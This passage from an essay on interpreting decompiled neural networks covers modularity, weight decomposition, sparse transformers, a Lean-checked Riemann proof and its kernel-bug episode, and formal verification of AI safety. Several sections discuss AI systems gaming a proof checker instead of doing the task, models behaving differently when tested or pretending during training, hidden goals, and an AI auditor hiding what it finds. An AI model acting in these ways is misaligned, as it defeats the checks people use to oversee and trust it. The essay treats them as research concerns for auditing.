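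Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. If he is right, an unnamed variable might turn out to be a combination of several named ones.

### Fifty thousand wrong names in a million

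If software named a million variables and got 95 percent of them right, 50,000 names would be wrong. At the same accuracy, a decompiled Qwen3-32B would have about 165,000 wrong names, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate variables.

Nothing in the code shows which names are wrong. A language model can name a neuron it has misunderstood as fluently as one it has understood, and the program runs the same either way. Readers of ordinary software can often ask the person who chose a confusing name or look up the original design, but a neural network never had original names to compare with.

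The risk of error also grows with the number of variables a reader relies on. If 5 percent of names are wrong and the errors occur at random, the chance that every name is right is about 60 percent for ten variables and 8 percent for 50. A wrong name doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion, because it may be only slightly off or play a minor part, but readers won't know which conclusions to doubt.

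Checking a random sample of 1,000 names would give a fairly precise estimate of how many are wrong overall, but it wouldn't identify the wrong names outside the sample. Finding those would require a second test, applied to every name. Suppose 50,000 of the million names are wrong, and the test catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the right names. It would flag 45,000 wrong names and 47,500 right ones, and miss 5,000 wrong ones. At ten minutes per name, a person would need almost eight working years to check the flagged names, compared with 83 years for the full million.

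Even this depends on the second test making different mistakes from the first. If the same language model writes and checks the names, or if both steps use the same collection of texts, the second test will tend to pass the first one's errors. The 5,000 wrong names that still pass are also likely to be the most convincing ones.

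## Dividing the program into modules

The Linux kernel has about 43 million lines, and no engineer has to read them all. A programmer who wants the contents of a file writes something like this:

```
count = read(file, buffer, 4096)
```

The line asks for up to 4,096 bytes, puts them in `buffer` and returns how many arrived. The code that does this depends on whether the file is on a hard drive, a memory stick or another computer, and it can be very long. The programmer needs to know only the three inputs and the result, which make up the module's interface. An interface is narrow if little passes through it compared with what happens inside the module. Other engineers can rewrite the inside as long as `read` still gives the same results.

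The hardware doesn't enforce most of these boundaries. The kernel's parts share one memory, so a faulty driver can overwrite another part's data. Programmers keep to the interfaces because they and their colleagues have to read and change the code later.

Nobody reads a network while it trains, so its parts don't have to be kept separate for readability. All the attention heads and hidden layers share each token's vector, so any part can use whatever an earlier part wrote there. This is like a program in which every function shares the same global variables, which programmers learn to avoid.

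### Variables before modules

At the end of the 2022 essay, Olah argued that meaningful variables matter more than modules for understanding a program. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". In Olah's view, meaningful variables make understanding possible, while modularity only makes it easier. Clear variables would also provide a kind of modularity, because each weight would connect two features and a reader could consider it separately.

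Olah is right that variables come first. An interface consists of variables, so nobody can read one without knowing what they stand for. But how much modularity helps depends on the size of the program. Suppose a program has a million variables, and a reader spends one second on each pair that could affect each other. If the program has *m* modules of *s* variables, and each module exposes *k* variables to the others, the number of pairs is

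*m* × *s*(*s* − 1)/2 + *k*² × *m*(*m* − 1)/2

The table uses 1,000 modules of 1,000 variables and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Design | Pairs in the whole program | Time to read all of it | Time to read 1,000 variables and their outside links |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modules | 500 billion | 69,000 years | 139 years |
| Each module exposes 500 variables | 125 billion | 17,000 years | 35 years |
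| Each module exposes 100 | 5.5 billion | 760 years | 17 months |
| Each module exposes 10 | 550 million | 76 years | 4 weeks |

Dividing the program into modules hardly helps unless the interfaces between them are narrow. If they are, one person can read a module in a month and a team of 76 can read the whole program in a year.

The calculation counts every possible link, but most variables in a real program affect only a few others. If each variable affected ten others and the reader knew which ones, there would be only 10 million links to read, which would take less than a year and a half. This is close to what Olah had in mind. But the consequences of a change would still be hard to work out, because it could reach a million variables in six steps. In a modular program, a change inside a module can affect the rest of the program only through the few variables the module exposes. People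 may be unable to understand a program of this size unless it is modular.

### Whether skills come apart

If a network were modular, researchers could remove one skill without affecting the others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried this in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), using small networks trained on an artificial task. The input had six switches and 18 other bits. Each switch selected three of the 18 bits, and the network had to output whether the number of ones among the selected bits was odd or even. The networks learned the task for each switch alone and for two combinations, switches 1 to 3 and switches 4 to 6.

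The two combinations use different bits, so a network could handle them with different neurons. The researchers removed as many neurons as they could while preserving the network's skill at the first combination, then briefly retrained it on that combination. They could often still recover some of its skill at the second, so the two skills must have shared neurons. The amount of overlap depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks the skills separated cleanly.

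In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a combination of four switches. Of 40 networks, 27 learned the combination when the training also included the four switches separately, and none did when it didn't. The networks probably learned the simple skills first and then built the harder one from them, much as programmers build new functions from old ones. We should therefore expect some sharing between skills, which needn't make a program hard to read if the shared part has a narrow interface.

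The researchers also tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to a model that only predicts Python code. They removed the parts that seemed to matter least for Python and retrained the rest. Removing parts at random worked about as well after moderate retraining, so the method had not found a set of Python neurons. This is only weak evidence that no such set exists, because the scoring method was simple and retraining may have rebuilt whatever was missing. Python may also be too broad a skill to isolate this way, since code includes comments in English and names from many subjects.

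The experiments on removing arithmetic neurons suggest that narrower abilities are easier to separate. Huang and colleagues conjecture that language models contain parts that would decompile to short programs. But a set of neurons that is easy to remove can still have a wide interface if it takes inputs from thousands of other neurons.

Michaud and colleagues ask whether a general model consists of many separate circuits for particular tasks or whether its ability comes from a single unified algorithm. Nobody has answered this question. If it is a single algorithm, there may be few modules to find.

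### Splitting the weights

Neurons, heads and layers may simply be the wrong places to look for boundaries. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. They split the weights themselves into components instead. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and four weights:

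```
[3  1]     [2  2]     [ 1 -1]
[1  3]  =  [2  2]  +  [-1  1]
```

The first component on the right responds to the sum of the inputs and the second to their difference. When the inputs are equal, the second component does nothing, and a reader can ignore it. Each of the four original weights contains a share of both, so nobody could find the components by looking at the weights one at a time.

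Braun and colleagues trained components to add up to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible needed for any one input. A single component can spread over several layers, so a fact such as "the sky is blue" could be one component even if many neurons help to store it. The method found the right components in three toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

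Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version to a real but small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the activations and writes another, like the two components above. A second network estimated how important each piece was for each token, from 0 to 1. Training then removed unimportant pieces, fully or partly, and penalised any change in the model's output. Some removals were random, and an optimiser chose others to change the output as much as possible.

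Only about 10,000 of the pieces did anything, and processing an average token required 205 of them. In a separate test, starting with up to eight times as many pieces hardly changed how many were used. This is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose feature counts depend on the size researchers choose. If the number of working pieces grew in proportion to a model's weights, excluding those for the vocabulary, a trillion-weight model would have about 360 million.

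Many of the pieces had clear roles. For example, one was active on "and", "or" and "but". In the attention layer that the researchers studied most closely, the pieces that determine where to attend were spread over several heads, so a decompiler that treated each head as a module would split them between modules.

The researchers also changed the model by editing a single piece, so that it predicted the "o" of a surprised face after the first character of an emoticon. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects than the edit. The researchers also say that they picked an easy case. Still, this was a small version of the modification test that a readable program should pass.

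The pieces reproduce the model only roughly. With just the important pieces switched on for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million features gave a similar result for GPT-4, but it replaced only one layer, whereas the pieces replaced all 24 matrices.

### Parts that combine correctly

Pieces that work separately may not add up to an explanation of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example in which someone invents one piece for every training input and switches on only that piece when the input appears. This giant lookup table would match the network perfectly but explain nothing. To rule it out, they require that the output stay the same whichever unimportant pieces are on or off. Explanations of two inputs can then be merged, because the pieces needed for one don't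 disturb the other.

Their decomposition only partly meets this requirement. When the optimiser had 20 steps to find a harmful combination of unimportant pieces, the model still wrote text that made some sense. With 320 steps, the damage was almost 50 times as great by their measure. They don't think complete robustness is necessary, since a thorough search can exploit noise that would never matter in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

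One of their case studies shows how much this requirement lengthens an explanation. Given `< u , v`, the model assigns a 55 percent probability to the closing bracket `>`. The researchers found 14 pieces that were enough to predict the bracket when they switched off everything else. But when the optimiser could switch unimportant pieces back on, those 14 failed completely, and an explanation that still worked was much larger. For the same bracket predicted two tokens earlier, right after `u`, it had 162 pieces.

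Simple deletion can also hide a part that matters. Removing certain attention pieces in the second layer of the real model cut the probability of `>` from 55 to 1.5 percent. Removing the same pieces from the larger explanation, with everything outside it switched off, left the probability at almost 100 percent.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to define what a good division would be. In their account, an explanation consists of parts and a wiring diagram that connects them. It is faithful if each part's description is detailed enough to reconstruct that part, so that putting the parts together reproduces the whole. "A mathematical function" would be a true description of any part, but nobody could rebuild the part from it. Among faithful explanations, the best is the shortest, where the length is roughly

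wiring + parts + the cost of relating the parts to human concepts

Splitting a part in two makes each half simpler but adds wiring. The split is worthwhile only if it shortens the wiring and parts combined by more than it adds to the effort of relating them to human concepts. Gauderis and colleagues warn that if the diagram becomes exponentially large, a reader can't work out how all the parts interact. They expect this to be avoidable because, by a theorem, any function that computers can calculate efficiently breaks down into smaller functions that each depend on only a few variables. The number of these smaller functions grows no faster than a polynomial.

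A transformer already breaks down into additions and multiplications of two numbers each, and a diagram of Kimi K3 at that level would have trillions of these operations. The theorem doesn't rule out that this diagram is the best available. Gauderis and colleagues provide a method for comparing ways of dividing a program into modules, but they haven't tested it on a large model.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own method. The method searches for a short description of the weights that matter for each input, which they call "merely a proxy" for the short description of the computation that a reader wants. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influenced another on a given prompt, but nobody can calculate the output from a diagram alone. The pieces are also much smaller than modules. The researchers have a procedure for grouping them but rarely used it, and it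 can't yet identify a mechanism whose pieces work on different tokens.

### Training a network to be readable

Developers could instead train a network to have few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the OpenAI experiments that produced the four-line program for quote marks. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

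They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple Python tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. For three tasks, they spent about a day each figuring out how the circuit worked, and counted the connections between its main parts and the rest of the network. These counts roughly measure how wide the interfaces are.

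| Task | Main parts | Connections to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right quote mark | 4 | 41, of which the task uses 9 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 |
| Close a list with one bracket or two | 6 | 283, plus 1,217 for 59 minor parts |

Gao and colleagues thought someone could work out the quote circuit without knowing the task in advance, but that this would be difficult for the other two circuits. They had chosen all three tasks because their circuits looked simple. So even in a network built to be readable, the interface could be narrow for one simple task and wide for another.

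Understanding the bracket circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that in a long list the average would become too weak, and the model would close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A reader of decompiled code should be able to make this kind of prediction.

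Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held for larger models, a developer who spent $1 billion on training would get a model only as capable as an ordinary one that cost $1 million to $10 million to train. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that both problems remain.

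Having fewer weights also doesn't guarantee that each one is easy to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to predict where each weight would matter, and the researchers tested the function on new text. One weight, for example, mattered around verbs of speech such as "shouted". They found reliable descriptions for 15 and 10 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary ones. The sparse models were much clearer, but most of their weights still had no short description, even though a description only had to predict when a weight matters, not what it does. Readers are still far from being able to take each weight in these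 models separately, as Olah hoped.

### Finding modules or building them in

Two methods are meant to give an existing model some of the benefits of sparse training. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their activations. They changed the sparse model's record of which quote mark had opened a string and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

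Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix in a trained model with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so that each unit between the two has only a few connections. They tried this on models with up to 27 billion weights, but in the larger models they replaced only one matrix at a time. In the smallest GPT-2 they replaced all 48, leaving about a third as many nonzero weights. The small errors in each matrix added up, and they had to retrain the remaining weights to bring the loss down from 3.90 to 3.44. The retraining used less than 1 percent of the training text and matched the loss of a model trained to be sparse from the start. But a third is still far more than one in 1,000, and the researchers caution that the units can interact with one another.

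Retraining can also separate skills. In the switch experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained some networks further on the first combination, with a penalty that pushed all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. Afterwards they could remove more neurons and could no longer recover the second skill.

Changing the weights creates a problem for an auditor, because the readable network is no longer the one people use. Retraining could remove a hidden fault from the readable copy but leave it in the original. The developer could avoid this problem by releasing the readable copy instead, but customers would have to accept any loss of ability.

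A decompiler for a model trained in the ordinary way has to work with whatever boundaries training produced. It can sort the code into files and name them sensibly, but it can't make the interfaces between them narrower than they are in the network without changing the inner steps. If a thousand neurons in one file affect a thousand in another, a faithful program has to include those links somewhere. So far, researchers have found small pieces with clear roles, and a few simple circuits in networks built to be readable. Nobody has yet divided an ordinary language model into modules that different people could read separately.

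## Having machines check or read the program instead

Even if people can't divide a decompiled model into parts small enough to read, they may still be able to use the code. A computer could prove that the program has a certain property, or an AI system could read the program and report back. Mathematicians have recently had to try both with proofs far too long for a person to read.

### A proof that nobody has read

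The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). At 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than 42 working years to read it.

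A computer can do the job in minutes, because checking a proof is much simpler than understanding it. Here is a proof with three lines:

```
1. every multiple of 4 is even     (already proved)
2. 12 is a multiple of 4           (already proved)
3. 12 is even                      (from 1 and 2)
```

A checker accepts line 3 if one of its rules derives it from lines 1 and 2, regardless of what the proof is for. A longer proof takes more time to check but needs no extra rules, so a small checker can verify a very long proof. In Lean, this checker is called the kernel.

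Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, exported the proof as a file of 61.6 gigabytes, nearly as large as the weights of Qwen3-32B. One checker accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

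People did have to read the statement that the code proves. In simplified notation, it looks like this:

```
for every complex number s:
    if zeta(s) = 0
    and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...
    and s is not 1
    then the real part of s is 1/2
```

The statement relies on Mathlib's definition of `zeta`, the function the hypothesis is about, and experts had already vetted that definition. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement.

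### What the shorter version shows

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, Claude, and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems that was about 220 times shorter. According to Rubinstein, it has about 76,000 lines, which one person could read in about ten weeks. The shorter proof passed the same kinds of checks.

A decompiled model might not shrink as much. Alpöge had made no effort to be brief. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that he found big numbers funny and that most of the proof was probably unnecessary. The reduction was also unusually large. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) mentions a machine-written proof about sphere packing that shrank only from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

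Mathematicians can replace a proof with any other proof of the same theorem, even one that uses a completely different argument. Most substitutions of that kind would make a decompiled program unfaithful to the model.

Sernau and colleagues also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines. It is four times as long as the compact edition, so the shortest version of a text isn't necessarily the easiest to read.

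People were certain of the theorem well before they understood why it was true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said a few days after the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

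### How far to trust the checker

A proof that nobody has read is only as reliable as the software that checked it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. A slightly outdated version of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example of the kernel bug.

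*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a worry that AI agents might look for such bugs instead of writing the proof they were asked for. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to. The worry would be more serious if the model under audit, or a closely related one, wrote the proof that the audited model is safe.

Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that the proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent, and that bugs could remain in the compiler that turns the checker into machine code. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language with a different compiler. A false proof would now have to get past both versions, as well as several checkers that other people wrote. No one has nearly as much reason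 to trust a decompiler.

### What people still have to read

The statement is harder to check than it may seem. Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is 3 or more. Writing this in Lean with the standard type for natural numbers is a mistake, because that type includes zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

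That mistake makes the statement false, so attempts to prove it would fail and alert people. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code for about 290 theorems. By Buzzard's count, around 38 of these pieces of code don't state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. OpenAI hadn't said that they did, but anyone who knew only that the code passes Lean's checks could easily have assumed it.

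Some statements are also long. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebra. Understanding its statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

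### Proving that a model is safe

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023, in *Provably Safe Systems*, that people should trust powerful AI in the same way. Their plan is roughly this:

1. Developers train a neural network as usual, because training is good at discovering how to do things.
2. AI tools decompile the network into ordinary code.
3. People write a specification for the code.
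4. AI tools look for a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. A small checker verifies the proof, and computers run only code that has passed.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the code and the proof may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Under their plan, people would read only the specification and perhaps the checker. The extracted program would run in place of the network, so no one would have to prove that the two behave the same. Existing tools can prove that only for small networks.

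David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues put this plan into a wider framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their guarantees need a specification, a verifier that produces a checkable proof, and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The world model is necessary because most harm happens outside the computer. Even if a program is proven never to print a certain chemical formula, a reader might still be able to make a poison from what it does print.

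Every part of this is difficult at the scale of a frontier model. A proof finished in 2009 showed that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, met their specification. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 per line of code. At the same ratio, a program of 16 million lines, the low estimate for Qwen3-32B, would need a proof of about 370 million lines.

AI has made very long machine-checked proofs less impractical. Hales reports that Anthropic's system wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At that pace, 370 million lines would take about ten months. But a trillion-weight model could need 25 to 50 billion lines of code, and so about a trillion lines of proof. De Moura says that Lean's current way of using external checkers doesn't scale even to libraries of a billion lines.

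A claim also has to be true before anyone can prove it. Mathematicians have good reasons to think the Riemann hypothesis is true, though no one has proved it. But "this model never helps anyone build a weapon" is probably false of any model trained in the usual way, since users keep finding prompts that get around a model's training. A faithful program would reproduce those failures, so developers would have to fix it before they could prove the claim. To fix it, they would need to understand it or trust an AI system that did.

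### Specifying "harmless"

The main objection to all these plans is that nobody can write the specification people most want. Compare two attempts:

```python
# invented example
def dose_is_safe(answer, patient):
    return answer.dose_mg <= patient.max_dose_mg

def is_harmless(answer, reader, world):
    ...    # nobody knows what to write here
```

Whether an answer is harmless depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. The same paragraph about a toxin can help a doctor or a poisoner. Developers could use a neural network to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and then prove that the model only gives answers the classifier labels harmless. But the classifier would be another program that nobody had read, and the proof would still hold if the classifier labelled harmful answers harmless.

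Andrew Dickson raised a related objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a description of the human body or society accurate enough to prove useful things about how an AI's actions will affect them.

Defenders of the approach reply that narrower properties are still worth proving. Programmers can define precisely what it means for a dose to stay below a limit, or for software to leave files outside a certain folder alone. But developers can enforce many of these properties without decompiling the model. If a short function, perhaps 50 lines long, can check whether an answer is acceptable, developers can run it on each answer and block the bad ones. They would then need to prove only that the function works.

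Decompiling would be more useful for properties that no single answer can reveal. One example is that a medical model gives the same advice to two patients who differ only in nationality. Another is that a model behaves the same whether or not the prompt suggests that someone is testing it. The first is easy to write as a specification because it compares two runs of the program:

for all prompts *p* and countries *a*, *b*: answer(*p* with *a*) = answer(*p* with *b*)

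The second is harder, because somebody has to define what counts as suggesting a test. An auditor could find the variable named "this is a test" and ask for a proof that it never affects the answer. But if the name were wrong, the proof would still be valid, but it would be about a variable that represents something else.

Specifications can also be too weak without anyone noticing. The dose function above accepts a negative dose, and a dose of zero for a patient who will die without the drug.

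### Proofs about a tiny transformer

Researchers have tried to prove things about trained transformers, though only very small ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used models with one attention layer and no hidden layers. The models read a short list of numbers and output the largest. They wanted to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, such as that it is right on at least 90 percent of all lists.

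The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. The result is exact and requires no understanding of the model, but the method soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer. There are about 10<sup>18</sup> lists of ten numbers. For a language model with GPT-2's vocabulary and prompts of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts has about 4,700 digits.

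A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, and to do so it has to use the way the model works. These models pay most attention to the largest number and copy whatever they attend to. Suppose that attending to a number *t* adds copy(*t*, *c*) to the score for answering *c*, and let *m* be the largest number in the list. Leaving out some smaller terms, the lead of the right answer over a wrong answer *c* is

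*w*<sub>*m*</sub> × [copy(*m*, *m*) − copy(*m*, *c*)] + the sum over the other numbers *t* of *w*<sub>*t*</sub> × [copy(*t*, *m*) − copy(*t*, *c*)]

where each *w* is a share of the attention. The model is right if the lead is positive for every *c*. Instead of working out the second part for each list, a proof can assume the worst value it could have. If the lead is positive even then, the model is right on every list of that kind. A proof that considers only the largest number, the last number and one distractor has about 262,000 combinations to go through, and this total grows far more slowly with the length of the list.

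But worst-case assumptions can lower the bound, because a proof may fail to cover some lists that the model gets right. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof and applied them to 151 trained models. The bounds ranged from almost 100 percent for brute force to less than half for some of the shortest proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave better bounds.

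This also provides a way to grade explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a verifier that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. A wrong explanation can make the bound useless but not false, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. This is especially useful if the writer is an AI system.

The main obstacle was noise. Gross and colleagues could describe a matrix as a simple pattern plus small leftovers with no pattern, but a proof that doesn't treat each leftover individually has to cover the worst case, in which they all push in the worst direction. In a vector of 5,120 numbers, as in Qwen3-32B, equal-sized errors with random signs typically add up to about 72 times one error (the square root of 5,120). The worst case is 5,120 times one error, which is about 71 times larger. That excess can multiply from layer to layer until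 the bound is too loose to be useful.

The researchers also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from their proofs.

Later work has extended the method to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine pairs of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that ran about three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. They couldn't get a useful bound from previously published explanations, which showed that those explanations were incomplete. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) found a compact way to describe the hidden layer in a network for modular addition. Earlier proofs had still relied on checking that layer case by case. Nobody has published a bound of this kind for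 a whole language model of useful size.

### Whether checking needs insight

People checked the Riemann proof without understanding it, while the compact proofs needed more understanding the shorter they became. These results are consistent because the first is about checking a proof and the second is about finding one. Finding a proof requires using some structure in the problem, because brute force is infeasible, but checking it requires only the rules. A mathematician and an AI system found the Riemann proof together, and everyone else could check it without their insight.

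People might therefore not need to understand a frontier model themselves, as long as an AI system does and can turn its understanding into a proof. This works only if the model has enough structure for the proof to use. If part of the model's behaviour is the net result of millions of small weights that follow no pattern, even a perfect mathematician might find no proof much shorter than trying every input.

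### Explanations for computers only

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Jacob Hilton works, focuses its research on finding explanations of neural networks that a computer can use, whether or not people can understand them. An explanation could be as large as the network itself.

ARC gave up on strict proofs at the outset. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate instead of a guarantee. Suppose one neuron is active on 1 percent of inputs and another on 2 percent. Without further information, a strict proof can show only that both are active on between 0 and 1 percent of inputs. A heuristic argument estimates 0.02 percent by assuming that the neurons are independent until someone points out a connection. If both are found to respond to legal text, the estimate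 goes up. Heuristic arguments would help with the noise that spoiled the compact proofs, and Gross and colleagues also suggest using them.

Such an explanation could be used to estimate how often a model will do something disastrous, even if the behaviour is too rare to turn up in tests. It could also be used to flag when a model gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. For example, if an explanation accounts for a model's good behaviour during training, and the model later behaves well in a way the explanation doesn't cover, the model may be pretending.

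The results so far are modest. Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small language models would output very rare tokens. One method searched for inputs that produced the token, and the other extrapolated from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. Both did better than random sampling, but the extrapolation method, which is closer to what ARC hopes for, did worse than the search. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, each with fewer than 1,500 weights. The challenge is to explain a network well enough to estimate its accuracy more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. ARC had not managed this for all of them, although the largest has about a billionth as many weights as a frontier model.

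It is also unclear whether a suitable explanation always exists. ARC has turned this question into a conjecture about circuits that scramble strings of bits. Take a circuit that turns each string of 30 bits into another, with no two strings giving the same result. About a million of the inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, around 1,000 of their outputs would also end in ten zeros. If none did, that would be so unlikely that it seems there must be a reason. ARC conjectures that for every circuit with this property there is a reasonably short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, and that almost no random circuit would pass the check.

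If the conjecture is false, some networks may behave well for no reason that anyone could write down, in code or otherwise. If it is true, ARC still has to find the explanations and formally define the disaster whose probability it wants to estimate.

### AI systems as readers

An AI system could instead read the decompiled program as a programmer would, summarising each part, answering questions and flagging anything a person should look at. People do not need a specification for this, because they can ask about harm in ordinary words and rely on the AI's judgement.

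AI systems are good at finding faults in code. A burst of bugs in Lean's kernel came to light in mid-2026, and both de Moura and Breitner attribute this to AI. But the Lean kernel is small and well documented, and its variables have sensible names.

Evidence about finding faults inside a model is weaker. In 2025 Anthropic built an agent to investigate a language model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Working alone, the agent identified the goal in 13 percent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent. The agents could talk to the model and look at features from a sparse autoencoder, but they had no decompiled code. Today's systems are much more capable and would probably do better.

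Explaining is a different skill from finding bugs, and the Riemann proof offers an early test of it. Within two days, Rubinstein had used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide for human readers. The guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. It includes a list of what is missing. The three AI systems had a complete and correct proof to work from, but they had not yet produced an explanation that a mathematician could follow from beginning to end.

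A summary can also be wrong when the code is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof of a result about fluid flow with the Lean code that was supposed to verify it, and finds that the two arguments don't correspond. The Lean proof could still be valid, but that wouldn't show that the written argument is correct. Similarly, an AI's fluent description of a module in a decompiled model might not match the code, and an auditor who reads only the description could miss the difference.

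If the AI reports a fault, people can usually test the claim. The Collatz "disproof" came down to a short example that anyone could run. But if the AI reports that 25 billion lines contain nothing dangerous, nobody can check that without reading the lines. If it flags one line in 100,000, one person would need about seven months to review the 250,000 flagged lines. The reviewer would learn which flags were false alarms, but not what the AI missed.

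Auditors can estimate how many faults an AI reader misses by planting known ones, as in Olah's auditing game. If the reader finds 95 of 100 planted faults, it may find about the same share of the real ones, provided they are equally hard to find. Faults that arose in training, or that someone hid on purpose, may be harder.

Auditors who rely on an AI reader therefore have to trust the reader instead of the program. The reader is also a large neural network that nobody has decompiled. If it comes from the same company as the model under audit and learned from the same data, it may have the same blind spots. In the worst case, it might also share an undesirable goal with that model and have a reason to hide what it finds. Auditors could use several readers from different developers, or an older model that they have more reason to trust but that understands less. Readers from different developers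 could still fail together, as two checkers written by different people did on the same proof in the Collatz episode.

Lean's developers could prove that a checker was correct because "never accepts a false theorem" is a precise specification, but "gives an honest and complete summary" isn't precise enough to prove that an AI reader meets it. The best available substitute is to make AI readers state their findings in a form that a computer can test. For example, "this module handles dates" is hard to check, but a computer can test "removing this module changes the output only on text that contains a date" on millions of documents. In a small enough program, it might even be possible to prove that claim.

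### Which method suits which purpose

The table shows how the three methods would serve the purposes people might have for the code if all three worked at full scale. So far, only AI readers have a chance of working at that scale.

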